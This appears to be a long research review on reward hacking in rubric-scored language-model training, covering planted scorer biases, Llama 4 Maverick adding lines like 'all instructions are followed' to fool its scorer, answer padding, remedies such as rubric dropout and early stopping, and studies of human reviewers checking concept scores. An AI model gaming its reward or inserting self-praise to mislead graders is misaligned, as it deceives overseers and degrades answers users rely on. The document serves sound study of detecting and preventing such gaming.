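Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the fixed format in the medical task, perhaps because those features seldom appeared there initially.

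| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good replies and in poor ones during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. Within each task, gaming began later when the ratio was lower. A feature that often appears in good replies is rewarded along with them and spreads early, while one that appears mostly in poor replies is held back by their low scores. There were only six runs, but the pattern is a problem for auditors because a bias that appears in good work is also harder to notice.

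Once gaming began, how fast it spread depended on how hard the feature was to produce, much as the Kenyan phone users changed whatever was easiest to change. When Wang and colleagues asked the model for each feature directly, it produced self-praise 95% of the time but the fixed format only 66% of the time. The fixed format was the only bias that spread slowly.

The damage also varied by bias. On HealthBench, the model scored 47.4 after training without a planted bias, 44.4 with the bias for certain words and 43.2 with the bias for blessings. With the bias for self-praise, it scored 36.1, below the 42.8 it had scored before any training.

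Self-praise also appears when nobody has deliberately rewarded it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that during early training runs, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which misled the scorer into crediting them. The team responded by training the scorer on people's verdicts, which raised its agreement with human labels from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring that the reply be free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations and the other that it be complete.

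He and colleagues report that the added criteria solved the problem, though they give examples rather than counts. Those criteria had an unusually large effect because a reply earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. A single self-congratulating line could therefore reduce the reward from 1 to 0, whereas in a weighted sum of ten equal criteria it would reduce the reward by a tenth. The all-or-nothing reward also did better than a fractional one on the team's benchmark, 58.1% to 53.6%, partly because the benchmark counts only replies that meet every criterion. On conversations with several turns, the fractional reward did better, 64.4% to 56.4%.

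Tests on single concept scores, mostly with images, give no reason to think that naming the concepts protects a system from manipulation. Some earlier studies found concept models harder to mislead than ordinary classifiers, while others found their individual concept scores easy to disrupt. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, conclude that these studies measured different things. A concept bottleneck changes where a system is sensitive without reliably making it less sensitive, and the effect depends on the list of concepts and how similar the possible answers are.

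### Remedies for a fallible scorer

The most direct remedy is a better scorer, which lowers exploitation rates a great deal but is expensive because it has to grade every reply at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they trained with the cheaper model and used Sonnet for occasional checks. In their medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, Sonnet's score for the replies peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

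To counter this, they leave out a random part of each rubric, such as half the criteria, whenever they compute the reward. They score all replies to a question with the same reduced rubric, so the comparison stays fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only when that criterion is in use. The table shows Sonnet's scores on new questions.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
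|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria from the rubric slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, training on the whole rubric and stopping at the peak would have produced a model scoring 67.5, ten points above the later average with half the criteria dropped. Stopping at the peak mattered more than dropping criteria here, but finding the peak requires a better judge or some other signal.

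Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each is independently left out half the time, both are missing only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by leaving out similar criteria together. Leaving out 60% of the criteria individually gave slightly worse results than leaving out none, probably because the remaining ones no longer covered everything that mattered. One advantage for an oversight rule is that the published rubric stays the same, and people can still judge the finished model against all of it.

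The self-internalization gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues propose, is a signal for when to stop that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write replies, and then measure how probable the policy finds those same replies with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the two averages are −1.5 and −1.2, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of reply it would write with the rubric in view. In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap and the score peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak scorer's own reward showed no sign that training should stop until the last checkpoints. In the weak medical setting, across three model sizes,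 stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% on the panel's score, while stopping at the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

Those savings are modest. The signal also can't detect when the rubric rewards the wrong things, because it only measures how closely the policy's ordinary replies resemble the ones it writes to satisfy the rubric.

### When the rubric is at fault

Even the strong scorer did not prevent that problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared replies from the original model and from the medical model trained with the strong scorer. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. The next table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

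| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded adding material. Criteria that required something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a writing style, had 90.2% of the weight. Those that required correctness or the absence of something had 8.6%. During training, replies grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the policy met rose from 26% to 60%, while the share it met of criteria about what to leave out fell from 59% to 53%.

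The test without the rubric also has a weakness, because it instructed the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate reply, which favours the original model's style. No people compared the replies, and the decline was smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Still, all three judges found the trained model less accurate and less relevant, and a reader would care about both.

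#### How the sum invites padding

According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), missing criteria are only part of the explanation. In the medical training the paper reports, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

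Before training the model, the researchers identified what the reward encouraged by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Any company could run this test on its own rubric.

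They then kept the criteria word for word and changed only how the scores combine. Suppose a group of criteria gives 5 points for sending the user to hospital, 3 for listing danger signs and 2 for mentioning drinking water. If the points are summed, a reply that omits the hospital still gets 5 of the 10. If the group counts only when all three criteria are met, the same reply gets none. This grouping recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the scorer judge the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, and cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost nothing.

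The full method, ProRubric, also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 35.0 on the question-specific criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, much better than training on the sum but still far below the untrained model's 54.1. In writing and dialogue, however, judges without a rubric preferred the sum-trained models to the untrained ones. Grouping lets one wrong "no" cancel the credit for a whole group.

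#### Rebalancing the criteria

A long rubric may have a dozen criteria about content and two about style. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chat replies into five dimensions and found that the total score kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated. Within that dimension, conciseness scores fell steadily.

They correct this by comparing replies to the same question on one dimension at a time. For each dimension, they subtract the average score for those replies from each reply's score and divide by the standard deviation. They then average the results across dimensions, which gives every dimension equal influence, however many criteria it contains. Late in training, the resulting model scored 72.5 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary sum and 69.5 when half the criteria were left out at random.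 On medical questions, where the criteria were already more balanced, the method did no better than leaving out criteria at random.

A simple average of the five raw scores did worse than no remedy, at 64.8. Averaging gives the most influence to the dimension whose scores vary most, so it replaces one imbalance with another.

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights continually instead. It multiplies each criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)², where P measures how fully the best current replies satisfy that criterion. The multiplier is 0.01 when P is 0.9 and 0.36 when P is 0.4, so training shifts toward criteria the model satisfies less fully. The better of the method's two versions beat the best fixed weights in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average.

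Yang and colleagues tested one such scheme, which favours criteria on which the current replies differ most, and it did worse than leaving the weights alone (27.0 against 28.2). They suspect that it concentrates the pressure on whatever the policy is learning to game. Huang and colleagues' method could have a similar weakness if a criterion goes unmet because the scorer can't recognise it properly. Weights that change during training are also harder to audit, because the published numbers no longer show what the model was rewarded for at a given step unless the developer records every change.

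#### Finding what the rubric leaves out

Xia and colleagues fill gaps in the rubric with an ordinary reward model trained on preferences. They first subtract the part of the reward model's score that the rubric's dimensions already predict, so that the model adds mainly what the rubric misses. On the same chat benchmark, the rubric alone scored 67.4, the reward model alone 77.1, a plain sum 78.1, and the version with the subtraction 79.6.

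The opaque reward model beat the rubric by almost ten points on its own. The gap might be smaller for a narrow safety rule, because Arena-Hard measures general preferences between chat replies, which such a model learns to predict. But a company that adopts this remedy reintroduces a score that nobody can interpret, like the score from the existing reward model in OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards.

Researchers can also search for gaps in a rubric and describe them in words. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write replies that meet every criterion but still fail the user, and another to revise the rubric to catch them. For example, a rubric that only checks whether a reply names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to a reply that also places Paris in Asia. Training with the revised rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The first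 model can expose only the tricks it produces, so the model being trained may still find others.

### Whether separate scores make gaming easier to see

One argument for naming concepts is that a single score hides too much. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes much reward hacking to rewards that compress a complex goal into one score, and expects rubrics to narrow the loopholes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that when a holistic judge compares two replies and implicitly gives ten criteria equal weight, a difference on one criterion changes the overall comparison by only a tenth as much, and the other nine can easily outweigh it.

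In most of these experiments, though, the scorer rated the criteria separately, and the policy gamed them anyway. Separate scores make only some kinds of gaming easier to notice. When a policy neglects one quality in favour of others, the training scorer's records can show it, as they did for conciseness. When the scorer gives credit by mistake, its score for that criterion rises as it would for a real improvement. A stronger judge has to expose the error, and separate scores then help identify the criterion responsible. When the rubric omits something, none of the listed scores needs to fall. In the medical experiment, the warning came from judges who gave an overall opinion without the rubric. A company that reads only its concept scores could miss the last two failures, so it also needs an occasional holistic judgment.

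None of these experiments directly compares how soon people or monitoring systems notice gaming from separate scores and from a single one. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who gave a language-model agent the rubrics, replies and total rewards from their six gamed runs, but not the separate record of the planted bonus. The agent's estimates of when gaming began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of one run. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the gaming in three of the six runs. So comparing early replies with late ones can reveal gaming even when the total is the only score available. But all six runs contained gaming, so this test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

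Separate scores can also make a reward easier to game. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding up separate verdicts did more damage than having the scorer judge the same list as a whole, even though the separate verdicts were easier to inspect.

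## Studies of people using concept scores

Named concepts are appealing partly because a person can read the scores, notice a mistake and correct it. In Koh and colleagues' 2020 experiments, software, rather than a person, replaced wrong scores with true ones. A company's reviewers would have to find the wrong scores themselves, with the system's verdict already visible. A few experiments have tested how well people do this.

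### Fraudulent emails and two kinds of sparrow

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 people recruited online. Of these, 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 classified birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each person classified ten items without feedback.

Most of them had advice from a concept bottleneck model with six concepts. For emails, these included "time pressure" and "problem alert", which point to fraud, and "reply request", which points to a legitimate message. For birds, they were visible features such as a striped chest or a white throat. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of the ten and wrong about two. They randomly assigned people to four levels of support:

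- no support
- the model's verdict, or label, alone
- the label and six boxes, coloured to show which concepts the model had detected
- the same display, but with boxes that people could click to change a concept and see whether the label changed

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

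The model alone would have scored 80%, so even the best groups beat it by only about three points.

On emails, all three kinds of support helped, and the differences between them were too small to be statistically clear. The concepts mattered more on the two emails that the model got wrong, where people who saw fixed concepts classified 68% correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. Unaided people did about as well as those who saw concepts, so seeing the concepts seems to have kept people from being misled by a wrong label without making them better at spotting fraud. The 13-point difference was barely statistically significant, and the misclassified emails came from a pool of six. The group with editable concepts had no clear advantage over the label-only group on these emails.

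On birds, both groups that saw concepts did clearly better than unaided people, while the label-only group did not. The direct comparison between the concept groups and the label-only group was inconclusive, so these results don't show that concepts are better than a label. The gains came from birds that the model got right, where accuracy was 74% without support, 85% with the label and about 90% with concepts. On birds that the model got wrong, the overall averages imply that unaided people scored roughly 69% and people with fixed concepts roughly 50%, although this difference wasn't statistically clear either. So on birds, concepts mostly helped people accept correct labels, although they may have helped people reject wrong ones on emails.

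The boxes also didn't fully explain the model's labels. They showed hard scores, but the model computed its label from soft ones, so the instructions warned people that the same boxes could lead to different labels. A company would create the same problem by showing its reviewers rounded scores beside a total computed from unrounded ones.

### Who corrects a score, and whether it helps

People who could edit the model's concept scores changed wrong scores more often than right ones. On emails, they changed 22% of the wrong scores and 9% of the right ones. On birds, where the features were easier to see, they changed 33% of the wrong scores and 5% of the right ones. But they left most wrong scores unchanged, and 36% of participants on emails and 35% on birds never changed anything.

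At these rates, editing can make a good scorer's results less accurate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no concept scores are right. At the email rates, people would correct 22 of the 100 wrong scores but make 81 of the 900 right ones wrong, lowering accuracy from 90% to about 84%. At the bird rates, they would correct 33 and make 45 wrong, for an accuracy of about 89%. Editing improves the scores only if the scorer's accuracy is below 71% on emails (22/(22 + 9)) or 87% on birds (33/(33 + 5)). These estimates probably overstate the loss of accuracy, since some people would have clicked to see what happened, then clicked back. Some email scores counted as right may also have been wrong. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts, they initially agreed on 90% for birds but only 74% for emails.

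For birds, final answers were 88% accurate on items with at least one intervention and 79% accurate on items with none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

#### The problem of self-selection

Excluding people who never intervened raised the editable group's bird accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79%. However, this comparison was no longer between randomly assigned groups. People chose whether to intervene, and those who did may have been more careful or motivated, while the label-only group still included people who would never have intervened.

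Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because leaving out the same kind of people from the email results produced no comparable improvement.

Their own regression results weaken that answer. The editable group's odds of a right answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were about 24% higher than unaided people's on emails after the exclusion, and 36% higher on birds. Intervening probably doesn't explain the email gain, since people were no more accurate on the emails where they intervened. The gain seems more likely to come from keeping the more careful people.

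The people who intervened at least once provide better evidence. On birds, their odds of answering correctly were 2.9 times as high on items where they changed a concept as on items where they didn't, after adjusting for differences between people and between birds. Motivation that stays constant throughout the task can't explain this. But people might change a concept when they can see a bird's features clearly, and then they would probably have answered correctly anyway. Researchers could settle the question by making the concept boxes editable on a random half of the items.

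### Signs of overtrust

A person overtrusts a system when they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies of overtrust. In one, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was correct on 70% of them. All 12 could see and edit the model's concepts, and seven edited them.

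When the experts did not intervene, they agreed with the model about 82% of the time. When they did, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time, which was closer to its real accuracy. Furby and colleagues interpret the first figure as overtrust. Agreement that high probably includes some wrong diagnoses, because a perfect doctor would agree with a 70% accurate model only 70% of the time. But overtrust may not explain those errors, since a difficult image can mislead a doctor and a model independently, and no doctors worked unaided for comparison. The experts who intervened were about as accurate overall as those who did not (78.6% against 78.0%).

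In the other study, 104 people played the card game Blackjack in eight groups of about 13. A move counted as correct if it matched a strategy guide. Seeing concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Only 23 of the 52 players who could edit concepts did so. Players agreed with the model on 87% of the moves where they edited concepts and 77% of the others, but those who edited were not significantly more accurate. The groups are too small to show whether editing helped more with one model than the other.

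About two thirds of the players' edits, and nearly half of the experts', seem to have been experiments. People moved a concept's slider back and forth, or set it to a middle value, to see how the model would react. This can teach someone how a rule works, but a company that treated every edit as a correction would collect many false labels.

#### More trust without more accuracy

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a system that looked for named signs of melanoma, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. The 116 clinicians in the study first worked alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and the signs it was based on.

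The system's diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the signs raised it to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the clinicians' ratings of their trust in the system rose by about 18%, and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. A company that only asked its reviewers whether they trusted the scores would therefore have judged the system a clear success. The clinicians' agreement with the system's wrong diagnoses also rose from 63% to 67.9%, but the plausible range for that change is from a 1-point fall to an 11-point rise, so the study can't settle whether overtrust increased.

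In the email and bird studies, people's overall trust in the system was about the same whether or not they could see concepts. People who had changed concepts were less confident than the label-only group that the system could outperform a human novice, perhaps because they had noticed its mistakes.

Visible mistakes can also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, people who could not edit the concepts tended to reject more of the model's correct labels when more of its concepts were wrong, while people who could edit them showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the trend within the first group was not.

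#### When people can read the weights

An older study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), tested whether a readable formula helps people catch its errors. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a weighted sum. The formula used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Everyone got the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. The study's four experiments had 3,800 participants in total.

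People who saw a two-feature formula with its weights were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better at following it when it was right. For an unusual apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the model's price was far too high, and people who saw the weights corrected it less than those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, with the weights distracting people from the odd apartment. When they added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected errors better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model's.

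Both changes would be easy to copy in an oversight system. A reviewer could give a verdict on a chatbot's reply before the scores appear, and the system could mark replies that differ from those used to test the rule. However, the participants in these experiments were members of the public valuing homes. A trained auditor who uses the same formula every day might not find the weights distracting.

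### How many concepts people can check

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how the length of a concept list affects the person using it. Its 125 participants saw photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and predicted which of four scene types a model would choose. Some participants marked 8, 16 or 32 concepts as present or absent, and a formula turned their marks into a score for each scene type. Others saw only ten example images for each type.

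| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct prediction of the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | n/a | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The predictions in the concept rows come from applying the formula to people's answers. They were barely better than predictions from example images, which took less time. When people chose between explanations of different lengths, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64, even though the longer lists explained more of the model's choices. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts.

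Gaebler and colleagues' rubric has 329 criteria, about ten times as many as the 32-concept list. At the pace of the 32-concept group, checking every criterion would take nearly eight minutes per item, and text would probably take longer than a photograph. This limit applies to people who check every concept in every case, but a team reviewing the rubric itself needs to do so only once per version and can divide the work.

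For individual cases, a system could show only the concepts that mattered most. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, showing 76 dermatologists only the explanation in which the system was most confident. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation, a statistically significant gain. The researchers suggest that showing every sign in the 2024 study, including doubtful ones, may have confused people.

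Besides the change in the list's length, the system was more accurate this time and the dermatologists had fewer questions to answer. They also saw the same 16 images twice, always with the explanation the second time, so practice may have helped. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because doctors tend to remember medical images poorly.

If a company shows reviewers only the largest contributions to a weighted total, they will see concepts that the scorer wrongly rated as present but miss those it wrongly rated as absent, because those contribute nothing. Reviewers would need to see some low scores too, especially for concepts with large weights.

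### What carries over to professional auditors

Content moderation is much closer to auditing chatbots than birdwatching is. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with real social media moderators. The moderators often ignored generic explanations, which didn't change their speed, but structured explanations made them 7.4% faster. This saves about two seconds on a 30-second review, which adds up over thousands of posts. The speedup doesn't show that the moderators' decisions improved.

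Clear concepts probably matter for auditors too. "Asks for private data" is like the bird features, because a reviewer can point to the request, while "misleads the user" is like the email concepts, on which even the researchers often disagreed. A company can expect more useful corrections on the first concept than on the second.

The low rates of intervention may not carry over to auditors, who can have training, enough time and a duty to check each score, whereas the online participants could ignore the boxes. But the experiments also gave people unusually good reason to check, since half of the emails were fraudulent and the model was wrong about one in five. An auditor might read a hundred replies without finding a violation, and these studies don't show how long people stay attentive under those conditions. Auditors may also have to read a long agent log and choose among several verdicts,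 while most of these tasks involved a short text or single image and two possible answers.

The biggest difference is that a policy in training adapts to the scorer, and nothing in the experiments did. Fraudulent emails are meant to deceive their recipients, but their writers weren't trying to trigger or avoid the model's six concepts. In training, the reviewer reads the same text as the scorer, so a confident false statement that the scorer accepts may convince the reviewer too. The scorers in these studies were also mostly small classifiers, which don't write fluent justifications for their mistakes.

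A company could test its reviewers by planting known errors in their normal work. It would change some scores that people had already verified, include some gamed replies from late in a training run, and count how many errors the reviewers fix and how many correct scores they make wrong. If they fix about 30% of 100 planted errors, the standard error of that rate is 4.6 percentage points. Hiding the system's verdict on a random half of the cases would also show whether seeing it makes reviewers more likely to repeat the system's mistakes.
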